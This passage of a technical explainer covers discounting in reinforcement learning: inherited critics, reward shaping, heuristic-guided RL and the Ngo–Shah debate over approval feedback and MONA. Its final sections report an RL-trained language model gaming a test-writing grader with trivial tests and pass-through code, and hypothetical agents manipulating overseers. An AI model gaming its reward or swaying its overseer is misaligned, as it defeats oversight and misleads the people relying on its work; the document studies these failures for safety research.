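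|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates at gamma = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Targets from the fixed critic | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the fixed critic, continuing is better in every state, and the agent walks to the end. The same values appeared for a while when an engineer lowered gamma but the target network still held older estimates. Here they last, because the critic never changes. (If the critic went on learning at gamma = 0.5, its long-range values would fade.)

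The learner is in effect maximising a different quantity:

r₁ + 0.5 × (r₂ + 0.9 × r₃ + 0.9² × r₄ + …)

The short discount applies only once, to everything after the first reward. Economists call this pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The weights add up to 6, compared with 2 for an ordinary learner with gamma = 0.5 and 10 for one with gamma = 0.9. In a corridor, the agent would give up an immediate reward of 0.3 for a final reward of 1 if the final reward arrives by the sixth move. For ordinary learners, the limit is the second move at gamma = 0.5 and the twelfth at gamma = 0.9.

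This agent chooses badly by its nominal objective, because at gamma = 0.5 walking the whole corridor from s1 is worth only 0.0625, while exiting is worth 0.3. Its behaviour can also be inconsistent. If exiting at s3 paid 0.47, the agent would still continue from s1 and s2, because the critic's values are based on reaching the end. But at s3 it would compare 0.47 with 0.45 and exit. The critic's values assume that an agent with gamma = 0.9 makes all the later choices, but this agent uses the short discount for every choice.

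Lowering gamma is therefore a weak safeguard if the critic stays the same. An agent with one discount factor walks the corridor from s1 only if gamma is above about 0.74, whereas an agent with the fixed critic does so at any gamma above about 0.41. Setting gamma to 0 still removes the critic from the target.

A small programming mistake could produce this effect in a network that takes gamma as an input. The correct target at gamma = 0.5 uses the next state's estimate for gamma = 0.5, multiplied by 0.5. If the program used the estimate for gamma = 0.9 instead, the learner would have the same far-sighted targets as above.

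Another form of mismatched discounting between actor and critic is already common. In theory, when the objective is discounted, an actor's update at step t of an episode should include a factor of gammaᵗ. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that engineers usually omit this factor but keep a discounted critic. When the real goal is undiscounted reward, they interpret the critic's gamma as controlling a tradeoff between bias, variance and how easily a network can represent the values.

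In the corridor with gamma = 0.5, the missing factor would reduce an actor's update at s5 to a sixteenth, but it would not change which action the critic's values favour there. The critic therefore determines such an actor's effective horizon. The fixed critic in the corridor has a longer horizon than the learner's objective, whereas in the usual mismatch the critic's horizon is shorter than the goal's.

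### Whether shared features are enough

A long-horizon output can also affect a short-horizon one through the hidden layers they share. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, help to explain how. They describe one-step TD learning in a table by how quickly the estimates change:

rate of change of V = R + gamma × P × V − V

R contains the expected immediate rewards, and P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The middle term adds information to the estimates about which states lead to which, even when there are no rewards. Lyle and Rowland also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that features shared by a very large number of value outputs come to reflect this structure.

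When gamma = 0, the bootstrapped term gamma * V(s') drops out of the TD error, so a myopic learner's value updates teach it nothing about rewards beyond the next step. If it shares hidden layers with a long-horizon output, its features can still encode how far away a reward is.

These features do not change the correct values for the short-horizon output. At gamma = 0 its target is the immediate reward, so the best estimate for continuing from s1 is 0. With enough capacity and data, the output learns to ignore features that don't help predict immediate reward. A myopic agent can then exit at s1 while another output of the same network correctly values continuing at 0.656. If an engineer switched the agent to that output, its behaviour would change at once.

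When a network has limited capacity, long-range value can distort its myopic estimates. Suppose the network has only one feature for continuing, and training at gamma = 0.9 has set it to 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the five states. The myopic output can only scale this feature by a constant. The correct myopic values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so if all the states are equally common in the data, the constant with the smallest squared error is about 0.29. The myopic estimate for continuing from s1 is then 0.19 instead of 0.

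If exiting gave a reward of 0.15, this supposedly myopic agent would continue from s1. With the usual reward of 0.3, it would exit in every state, including s5, where even a myopic agent should continue. The leak is a fitting error that can make behaviour worse at any horizon. A second feature active only at s5 would eliminate the leak.

The experiments so far give little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Fedus and colleagues tested whether shorter-horizon outputs help an agent that acts on the longest horizon, but not the reverse. Their shorter horizons were also fairly long. If all ten discount factors follow the formula they give for the largest, the smallest is about 0.97, a horizon of around 30 steps. Sherstan and colleagues included predictions at gamma = 0, but no agent acted on any of their predictions, and the features came from an agent that had already finished training.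 In Agent57, even the shortest horizon was 100 steps.

A direct test would be to train two agents that act only on a short-horizon output, one of which also has long-horizon outputs on the same network. Both would have to learn from the same recorded moves, on a task where short-sighted and far-sighted agents would make some different choices. Repeating the test with larger networks would show whether any difference in behaviour was a fitting error, because fitting errors should shrink as capacity grows.

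## Value functions inherited from earlier training

In the corridor, a learner with gamma = 0.5 walks to the end as long as its targets come from a fixed critic trained at gamma = 0.9. More often, an engineer loads an old critic as a starting point and keeps training it. Its long-range values then fade, but they can affect the agent's behavior for a while. With a tabular critic, we can calculate how long this lasts. With neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments on reusing trained agents, where inherited critics have often proved fragile.

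### What a new learner can take over

An engineer can carry over the critic's estimates, its features, the policy or the recorded data. The estimates depend most directly on the old discount factor. A learner that starts with 0.656 for continuing from s1 will continue until training changes that number. (Giving the learner old values as extra reward can have the same effect as starting from them.)

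The features may still contain some information about distant rewards, but a new output layer can learn not to use it, just as a myopic output on a shared network can.

An inherited policy repeats old behaviour even without value estimates. If it continues at s1 in 999 of 1,000 episodes, it will keep doing so until an update makes exiting more likely.

A stored move contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so a learner can compute a one-step target from it with any discount factor. The stored moves determine which estimates the learner updates.

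### How long the old estimates last

Suppose a learner keeps its estimates in a table, and in each sweep replaces every one with its target, r + gamma × max Q(s′, a′). Let Q* be the correct values under the new gamma, and let E be the largest gap between any estimate and its correct value. The correct values satisfy the same equation, so subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

gap after the sweep = gamma × [max Q(s′, a′) − max Q*(s′, a′)]

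The maximum is off by no more than the worst estimate, so if the worst estimate is initially wrong by E, the gap is at most gamma × E after one sweep and gammaᵏ × E after k sweeps. If the next state is random, the same bound holds for the average over next states.

The gamma in this bound is the new one, so a learner loses the old values faster when its new horizon is short. Suppose every step brings a reward of 1, which makes every state worth 100 at gamma = 0.99 and 10 at gamma = 0.9. Switching between these gammas leaves an initial gap of 90 in either direction, but the gap takes 43 sweeps to fall below 1 when the new gamma is 0.9 and 448 sweeps when it is 0.99.

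Suppose an engineer takes the corridor critic trained at gamma = 0.9 and retrains it at gamma = 0.5. If all the targets in a sweep use the estimates from before that sweep, each sweep has the same effect as one long interval between target-network copies. After one sweep, the estimate for continuing from s1 falls to 0.365, so the agent still continues. After two, it falls to 0.203, so the agent exits.

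One sweep is enough if the learner starts at the far end and uses each new estimate immediately. The estimate for continuing from s4 becomes 0.5 and the one for s3 becomes 0.25. Exiting at s3 is now better than continuing, so the estimates for s2 and s1 both become 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

A learner that updates each state as the agent leaves it, with a small step size, takes much longer. With alpha = 0.1, the first update at s1 is:

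0.9 × 0.656 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.729) = 0.590 + 0.036 = 0.627

Each pass multiplies the estimate by about 0.956. The agent needs 18 passes before exiting looks better at s1.

| Value of continuing | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from gamma = 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After 5 passes at gamma = 0.5 | 0.523 | 0.581 | 0.646 | 0.736 | 1 |
| After 10 passes | 0.416 | 0.463 | 0.523 | 0.639 | 1 |
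| After 18 passes | 0.290 | 0.328 | 0.394 | 0.560 | 1 |
| Correct at gamma = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even a myopic learner goes through this phase. With gamma = 0, the target for continuing from s1 is 0, so each update with alpha = 0.1 shrinks the estimate by a tenth. The agent walks the corridor eight times before the estimate falls below 0.3.

### What makes them last longer

The step size has the most obvious effect. With alpha = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the agent would need nearly 180 passes to change its choice at s1.

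Old values also persist in states that the agent no longer visits. After the 18th pass the agent exits at s1, so it stops updating the rest of the corridor. The estimates for continuing from s2 and s3 are still 0.328 and 0.394, so an agent placed at s2 would walk to the end, although exiting is better in both states at gamma = 0.5. Correcting the choice at s2 would take three more walks from s1, or about 60 episodes if the agent explored by continuing from s1 only once in 20 episodes.

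With a neural network, updates at visited states can move an unvisited state's estimate closer to the correct value or further from it. Freezing the hidden layers keeps the features fixed, but if those features can't represent the new values, some error will remain however long training lasts.

An actor can keep far-sighted behaviour from earlier training even after its critic has become short-sighted. Suppose the actor continues almost every time, and its critic has fully adjusted to gamma = 0.5 for that behaviour. The critic then values s1 at about 0.0625 and s2 at about 0.125. Continuing from s1 has a TD error of 0.5 × 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0, so it doesn't change the policy. Exiting has a TD error of about 0.24, but the actor gets that signal only when it exits, which might be once in 1,000 episodes.

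Engineers sometimes preserve old behaviour on purpose. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup (2026) studied agents whose policies build on a model that imitates recorded behaviour. If the original data are gone and this model keeps training on the agent's own recent moves, it soon loses the old behaviour and the agent's actions become less varied. Freezing the model improved further training across seven groups of tasks.

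The old critic's influence also depends on how the learner uses its values. *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation* (Rahman and Xue, 2023) uses them only in the baseline, which the learner subtracts from the return. The baseline mixes the old critic's estimate with a new critic's, usually giving the old one less weight as training goes on. When the old and new tasks were the same, the learner needed 2 million steps to reach a score that otherwise took 8 million.

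A baseline doesn't change which action the updates favour on average, because it is the same for every action in a state. At gamma = 0.5, the full return from s1 is 0.3 for exiting and 0.0625 for walking to the end. Subtracting the old critic's value of 0.656 gives −0.356 and −0.594, so exiting is still better by the same amount. If a one-step target used the same critic's estimate, continuing would be worth 0.365 and the updates would favour continuing. The argument for baselines therefore requires full returns, including in language-model training.

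### Experiments that change the discount factor, and those that don't

Most experiments on reusing critics keep the discount factor, gamma, fixed. They test whether old values persist and whether they help, but not whether long-range value carries over to a learner with a shorter horizon.

Two projects changed gamma while continuing to train the same network, but their reported results are for raising it. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a DQN agent's horizon, 1/(1 − gamma), grew by about 2% every 250,000 steps until gamma reached 0.99. On four of five Atari games, the agent learned faster than one with gamma fixed at 0.99, and on the fifth it learned about equally fast.

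OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar change in an agent for a team video game whose matches last tens of thousands of steps. The researchers took a skilled agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and resumed training with longer ones. Longer horizons raised its win rate against its earlier self, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though with diminishing returns. In a later training run, they gradually doubled the horizon to 6 minutes over a day or two.

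These agents had to learn about rewards that their old values had largely discounted. An agent with a shortened horizon would instead have to unlearn the value of such rewards. The table calculation suggests that this should be quicker, but neither project tested it.

### Reusing whole agents

Large projects have long reused trained agents because starting again can take months of computation. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should study this practice in its own right, and tested several ways of reusing agents.

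The simplest way to inherit a value function is to load the old network and continue training. In one experiment on ten Atari games, DQN agents that had almost stopped improving were trained for another million frames. Scores did not improve with the original learning rate, but a lower one raised them by 25% for one version of DQN and 50% for another. A low learning rate also makes old estimates last longer, so an engineer who used one while shortening the horizon would slow the removal of the old values.

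The main experiment transferred a policy to a new Q-learner. The teacher was a DQN agent trained for 400 million frames. The student trained for only 10 million frames, with access to the teacher's last million stored moves and, for the first 6 million frames, the teacher's policy. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, a student trained from scratch reached about 0.39. Pretraining the student's Q-network on the stored moves gave about half the teacher's performance, and further training improved this only slightly.

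QDagger, the method Agarwal and colleagues propose, trains the student to reduce TD errors and imitate the teacher at the same time, first on the teacher's data and then on the student's own. The weight on imitation gradually falls to zero. QDagger was the only method that outperformed the teacher within 10 million frames, and it did so in 75% of runs. The performance of several other methods collapsed when the teacher was withdrawn. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that imitation had pushed the student's Q-values away from values consistent with TD learning.

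Reuse did not always help. On a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, the old agent eventually got worse as its training continued. For the first 10 million steps, a new agent that learned from the old one did better than an agent trained from scratch, but after that the two performed about equally.

### Why pretrained critics unlearn

An agent that pretrains on recorded data often gets worse as soon as it starts to act. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the scale of the agent's value estimates. The paper studies conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimates for actions that aren't in the data so that the agent won't choose them. The estimates often end up far below any return the agent could get.

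Suppose such a critic in the corridor values continuing from s1 at 0.2 and exiting at 0.1. Both estimates are too low but in the right order for gamma = 0.9, so the agent continues. It then tries exiting, receives 0.3 and corrects that estimate. Exiting now looks better than continuing, so the agent gives up a good policy for a worse one. It can correct the estimate for continuing only by walking down the corridor, which it now avoids.

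Cal-QL stops lowering an estimate once the estimate falls to the return that the recorded behaviour earned from that state. If the recorded agent always continued, this floor would be 0.656 at s1 and the 0.3 would not mislead the agent. The change takes one line of code. Nakamoto and colleagues tested it on 11 robot tasks, such as walking through a maze and opening a door, and used both recorded and new data during further training. The average scores, out of 100, were as follows.

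| Method | After pretraining | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| IQL, which avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions | 50 | 69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the tasks. On one of them, turning a pen in a robot hand, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. With broad, varied data the two methods performed about equally, because CQL's values were already on a reasonable scale. Pretraining and further training always used the same task, a limitation that Nakamoto and colleagues acknowledge.

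In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) made the problem harder by discarding the recorded data after pretraining. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to almost zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then recovered to barely above its starting level. The critics' TD errors stayed small on new data but grew on the old data, so a researcher who measured them only on new data would have missed the damage.

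They attribute the fall to bootstrapping. The agent's first moves lead to unfamiliar combinations of states and actions, whose values the pretrained critic estimates as very low. These estimates enter the targets for earlier states and lower their values too. By the time the values recover, the policy has changed so much that the agent may be unable to regain its earlier performance.

Their remedy, Warm-Start RL, first runs the pretrained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and stores the moves. The critic and policy then train on these moves and later ones, using an ordinary method that doesn't lower the values of unfamiliar actions. This worked better than the alternatives on seven simulated tasks, and the Q-function stayed fairly close to its pretrained version. On a real robot that inserts a block with pegs into a frame, the pretrained policy succeeded 13 times out of 20. After 11 minutes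 of warm-up and seven of learning, it succeeded every time. A learner that kept the recorded data but had no pretraining had not succeeded after 50 minutes.

The warm-up is not always necessary. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports that collecting moves with the initial policy made learning steadier on a four-legged robot and a race car, but a robot arm learned well without this step.

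### Whether the old critic is worth keeping

Warm-Start RL inherits both a policy and a critic, so Zhou and colleagues tested each separately. Starting from the pretrained policy was crucial for fast learning. Starting from the pretrained critic helped in mazes, where the recorded data covered many situations, but made no difference in some other groups of tasks.

In a more recent study, *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) compared two learners on six simulated robot-arm tasks. Both started with the same policy, trained by imitation, but one had a critic pretrained on the demonstrations and the other had a randomly initialised critic. The pretrained critic gave little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped at first, the advantage later disappeared.

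The researchers argue that pretraining learns the wrong value function. The pretrained critic estimates returns for an agent that keeps following the original policy, but further training needs the values of the improved policy. Even when the original policy succeeded almost every time, its critic ranked actions somewhat differently from critics that had learned through successful reinforcement learning. Three ways of pushing the pretrained critic towards better actions without new experience did not close the gap.

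The set-up may also have limited what the pretrained critic could add. Each task had only 10 to 100 demonstrations, and half of every training batch still came from recorded data, so a randomly initialized critic could quickly learn much of what the pretrained critic had already learned. Zhou and colleagues' learners had no recorded data in their training batches, which may be one reason a pretrained critic helped some of them.

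Dong and colleagues found that collecting varied experience worked better than pretraining the critic. They trained several policies on the same demonstrations, ran them all, and used the resulting experience to initialize the learner's replay buffer. On average, this performed 1.26 times as well as ordinary critic pretraining. A single policy's actions were so similar that the critic could hardly distinguish good ones from bad.

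Others have replaced the old critic or added a second one. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the pretrained policy and give a new critic a short warm-up. In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) keep the old critic but train a second one on a mixture of old and new moves before the policy changes. The policy then learns from a weighted average of the two critics. This method improved performance by an average of 30% on a standard set of simulated tasks. The pretrained critics that helped PPO with language models had much less to unlearn, because they learned from fresh answers by the same model that PPO was about to train.

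### Building a critic from an imitation policy

An engineer with a policy but no critic can try to work backwards from the policy's choices. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, assume that people who demonstrate a task choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T). T is a temperature that sets how strongly they prefer the better actions. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

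Q(s, a) = V(s) + T × [log p(a) + H]

Here p(a) is the probability that the imitation policy takes action a, and H is the policy's entropy, the average of −log p over its actions. The learner runs the policy for a few episodes and estimates V from the returns. The other terms come directly from the policy, and the researchers set T to 1.

Q2RL makes two copies of this critic. One stays frozen and scores the imitation policy's proposed action, while the other keeps learning and scores a new policy's proposed action. The agent takes the action with the higher score.

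On a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task, one to two hours of practice raised the success rate for inserting a peg to 100%, 1.4 times the imitation policy's rate. The rate rose 3.75-fold for assembling pipes and doubled for packing parts into a tray. Choosing between the two policies' actions was essential. With that choice in place, starting the learning critic from the constructed values worked about as well as starting it at random, but Dodeja and colleagues kept the constructed values because they made early behaviour safer.

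Both copies used a discount factor of 0.99. With a shorter horizon, the formula would give a misleading critic, because only V(s) depends on gamma. The differences between actions come entirely from the demonstrators' choices, which reflect however far ahead they were looking. Suppose gamma is 0 and an imitation policy continues from s1 nine times out of ten. V(s1) is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and H is about 0.33. The formula gives 0.25 for continuing and −1.95 for exiting, when the correct myopic values are 0 and 0.3. A learning critic would gradually correct this, but the frozen copy would keep scoring continuing at 0.25. The gate would favour the imitation policy's choice to continue until the new policy proposed exiting and its critic had raised the score for exiting above 0.25.

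## Long-range value given as immediate reward

A learner with gamma = 0 ignores everything after the next reward, but that reward can include a forecast of later reward. If someone estimates that continuing from s1 is worth 0.656 and gives the agent that amount as an immediate reward for continuing, a myopic learner will continue. With similar rewards in the other states, it reaches a reward five moves away, even though its objective horizon is one step and it doesn't bootstrap. The forecast may come from a critic, from trial runs or from a person's judgement. The source matters for safety because some sources bring back the multi-step hacks that myopic training is meant to prevent.

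### Shaping rewards

Engineers often speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping, but a poorly chosen bonus can change what the agent should do. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also step backwards, and an engineer adds a reward of 0.2 each time it reaches s2. With gamma = 0.9, going back and forth between s1 and s2 forever is worth about 1.05, while collecting the bonus once and walking to the end is worth 0.86.

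Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack a particular form. In the safe form, the engineer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for every move:

gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential is 0 once the episode has ended. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it on leaving, so over a whole episode these gains and losses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. That amount doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may lead to worse policies unless the engineer can assume more about the task.

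Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that such shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's starting estimates. Suppose one Q-learner receives the shaping rewards and starts with every estimate at 0. Another receives only the ordinary rewards and starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) for every action. The first learner's TD error is:

r + gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + gamma × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

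Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state gives:

r + gamma × max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the second learner's TD error, so both learners make the same updates and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). They also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between actions' estimated values. The foresight that potential-based shaping adds therefore fades, as it does with an inherited critic that keeps learning.

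Both results assume that the shaping formula and the learner use the same gamma. If both use 0, the extra reward is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action, and the myopic agent still exits at s1. But suppose an engineer calculates the shaping rewards with gamma = 0.9, using the optimal values for that gamma as potentials, and gives them to a learner with gamma = 0. The immediate rewards are then as follows:

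| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit | −0.356 | −0.429 | −0.51 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Continuing is now better in every state. To see where the foresight comes from, write gamma′ for the learner's own discount factor and split the shaping reward in two:

gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [gamma′ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (gamma − gamma′) × Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping for this learner, so it works like a starting value. The last term is a permanent addition to the reward.

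### Lowering the discount and adding back the difference

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use this term on purpose to make long tasks easier to learn. Their learner has a reduced discount factor, gamma′, and a heuristic h, which is a prior guess at the optimal value of each state. Its reward for each move is:

r + (gamma − gamma′) × h(s′)

The method follows from the Bellman equation. Splitting gamma into gamma′ and the remainder gives:

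V(s) = the largest, over the available actions, of the expected value of [r + (gamma − gamma′) × V(s′)] + gamma′ × V(s′)

If h is the true optimal value function, the part in square brackets is the learner's new reward, and the whole line is the Bellman equation for a learner with discount factor gamma′. The original optimal values are the only solution to this equation, so the learner ends up with the same values and the same best actions for any gamma′ from 0 to gamma.

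The corridor confirms this for gamma = 0.9.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward for continuing, gamma′ = 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Value of continuing, gamma′ = 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| New reward for continuing, gamma′ = 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

For example, at s3 with gamma′ = 0.5, the new reward of 0.36 plus half of 0.9 is 0.81. With gamma′ = 0, the reward alone is the full value, so a myopic learner at s1 continues because 0.656 is greater than 0.3. Setting gamma to 0 removes a long-range critic from the learner's targets, but the critic's values still reach the learner through its reward.

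The agent still has to visit the later states, because a one-step learner that saw only s1 would learn nothing about what to do at s2. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep the episodes at their original length and shorten only the horizon of the updates.

A real heuristic will contain errors. If h is wrong by at most e in any state, the learner's values are wrong by at most:

e × (gamma − gamma′)/(1 − gamma′)

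With gamma = 0.9, the error is 0.9e for gamma′ = 0, 0.8e for gamma′ = 0.5 and 0.5e for gamma′ = 0.8. It disappears when gamma′ reaches 0.9, because the learner then no longer uses the heuristic.

The pattern of the heuristic matters more than its accuracy for choosing actions. Cheng and colleagues describe an agent that starts near the left end of a row of ten states and can move left or right. A small reward lies nearby on the left, and the route to the right includes a penalty. With a discount factor of gamma = 0.9, the best policy is always to go right. Halving gamma without a heuristic produces a very short-sighted policy.

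They then tried two heuristics. The bad one was the value function of this short-sighted policy, and with it the learner still missed the best policy at half the original discount factor. The good one was the value function of an agent that moves at random, and with it the learner found the best policy at half that factor or less. The random agent earns even less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values follow the same trend across the states as the optimal values.

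Because heuristics are imperfect, the method raises gamma′ towards gamma during training, so the learner relies on h early and on its own experience later. The method sped up several standard algorithms on simulated robots and computer games. Cheng and colleagues also prove that offline methods designed to underrate unfamiliar actions can produce good heuristics from recorded data.

### Spreading a final reward over earlier steps

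A prediction can also replace a delayed reward. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al.) trains a network on complete episodes to predict an episode's total reward based on the actions so far, then rewards each action with the resulting change in the prediction.

Suppose gamma is 1 and the episodes come from an agent that tosses a fair coin in every state of the corridor to decide whether to exit. Its average return from s1 is about 0.322. Continuing raises the prediction to 0.344 and exiting lowers it to 0.3, so the new rewards are 0.022 and −0.022, and a myopic learner would continue. Over a full walk the five rewards are 0.022, 0.044, 0.088, 0.175 and 0.35. Adding the starting prediction of 0.322 to the first reward brings the total to 1, the same as before.

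If the predictions are exact, the later rewards average zero after any action, and the learner needs only the immediate reward. This is true only while the agent behaves as it did in the episodes that trained the network. As the agent improves, the network has to learn new predictions.

Step rewards for language models can work the same way. Kazemnejad and colleagues use trial completions to estimate the chance of success, while SCALE uses a trained predictor, and both reward each step by the change in that chance. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem before it starts, 50% after its first step and 40% after its second, and its third step completes a correct answer. The steps earn 0.25, −0.1 and 0.6. These rewards add up to 0.75, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.25. This is potential-based shaping with gamma = 1 and the chance of success as the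 potential.

An engineer could instead reward each step with the chance of success after it, which would be 0.5, 0.4 and 1. A myopic learner would make the same choices, because the chance before a step is the same for every possible next step. A learner that adds up all its rewards could get more total reward by writing more steps, even if they didn't improve the answer.

Repeated myopic training on such rewards can amount to full long-range optimisation. In the corridor with gamma = 1, continuing from s1 has a value of 0.344 in trial runs by the coin-tossing agent, so a myopic learner starts to continue there. It also learns to continue in the other states, which raises the value of continuing from s1 to 1 in new trial runs. Each update is based on the reward for one action, but that reward comes from trial runs that include all the improvements so far.

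### The argument over approval feedback

An overseer can supply the forecast by giving approval feedback, a score for each action that reflects how good the overseer expects its consequences to be. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose critique Farquhar and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that training a myopic learner in this way has no clear safety benefit. The main argument has four premises:

1. A learner with gamma = 0 does not pass credit back from later rewards. To learn anything useful in the long run, it needs feedback that already includes the later effects of each action.
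2. If R is the ideal reward function, the best feedback of this kind is the optimal Q-function for R.
3. A myopic learner trained on that Q-function and an ordinary learner trained on R both do well by choosing the actions with the highest Q-values.
4. Working out which actions these are requires the same foresight in both cases.

Myopic training can therefore produce an agent that plans ahead, because training will favour planning if it helps the agent choose actions with high Q-values.

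Ngo also showed that the conversion works in reverse. For any approval function M(s, a), an ordinary learner has M as its optimal Q-function if its reward is:

M(s, a) − gamma × max M(s′, a′)

Suppose an overseer in the corridor always gives 1 for continuing and 0 for exiting. With gamma = 0.9, the equivalent rewards for continuing are 0.1 in each of the first four states and 1 at s5, and exiting earns 0. At s4, continuing is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, the same as the overseer's score. However, the equivalent reward may have to depend on the agent's actions, not just on the states it reaches.

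Ngo considers approval feedback much harder to provide than ordinary rewards. To train the Go program AlphaGo, its designers only had to reward it for winning. An overseer giving approval feedback would have had to judge the value of each move.

The feedback could still reward manipulation. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and whose finished novel would contain propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may sway the overseer's judgement. Ngo argues that if the prediction is too vague to sway the overseer, it is probably also too vague to train an agent that is good at complicated tasks.

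Rohin Shah, later the senior author on *MONA*, agreed with much of this, including that myopic training need not yield myopic thinking, that perfect approval feedback can be turned into perfect rewards, and that an overseer who could specify the right reward would be better off doing so. He argues for approval feedback because small errors in it are less likely to make disastrous behaviour worthwhile than small errors in a reward function. Gaining power or resources helps to maximise most simple rewards, but under approval feedback each step towards them would have to look good to the overseer. In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent learned to collect points by going round in circles. Shah argues that a person scoring its individual moves would not have approved of them.

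Shah also answered the objection about difficulty, arguing that someone has to predict the long-term effects of actions anyway, because no overseer can wait 100 years before giving feedback. Where waiting is practical, the overseer could watch the whole episode and then score each action. Ngo replied that this brings back the original problem. If a series of actions manipulates the overseer into admiring the final state, the overseer will approve of every action in the series. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should not let the episode run that long before scoring it.

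Ngo and Shah still disagree about how people judge actions. Ngo thinks that to train a capable agent, an overseer would have to predict outcomes and rate them, and so might as well look at the actual outcomes. Shah thinks people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and that methods such as having two AI systems debate each other could make the overseer more capable than the agent. Shah concedes that an overseer less capable than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

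In *43 - David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Filan put the novel example to Lindner, another of *MONA*'s authors. Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy could be optimal even under myopic training, but thought that training was much less likely to find it, because the early steps would not usually earn extra approval. Filan replied with the example of an agent that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased. If the overseer foresees being pleased and approves for that reason, each small step in that direction earns more approval. Lindner did not object to the logic and said the question was how often such cases would arise.

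### How MONA works and what it prevented

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains a myopic learner on the sum of immediate reward and approval. The approval may come from a person, a model of people's judgements or a written rule, but it must not depend on the action's observed results.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the mathematics is close to that of Heuristic-Guided RL with gamma′ = 0. They prove that if the approval is the expected value of the next state under some expert policy, and the agent optimises perfectly, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and so is optimal if the expert is. The theorem also implies that if the reward has a loophole and the approval comes from the optimal value function for that reward, the agent will learn to exploit the loophole.

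The researchers tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two tasks with two steps each. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, with the score for the first step serving as approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also passed the second reward back to the first step.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but it did worse on a separate set of good tests. Lindner told Filan that the scoring model probably also gave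 higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. This may have helped MONA, but the same model scored the ordinary learner's tests, and that learner still learned the hack.

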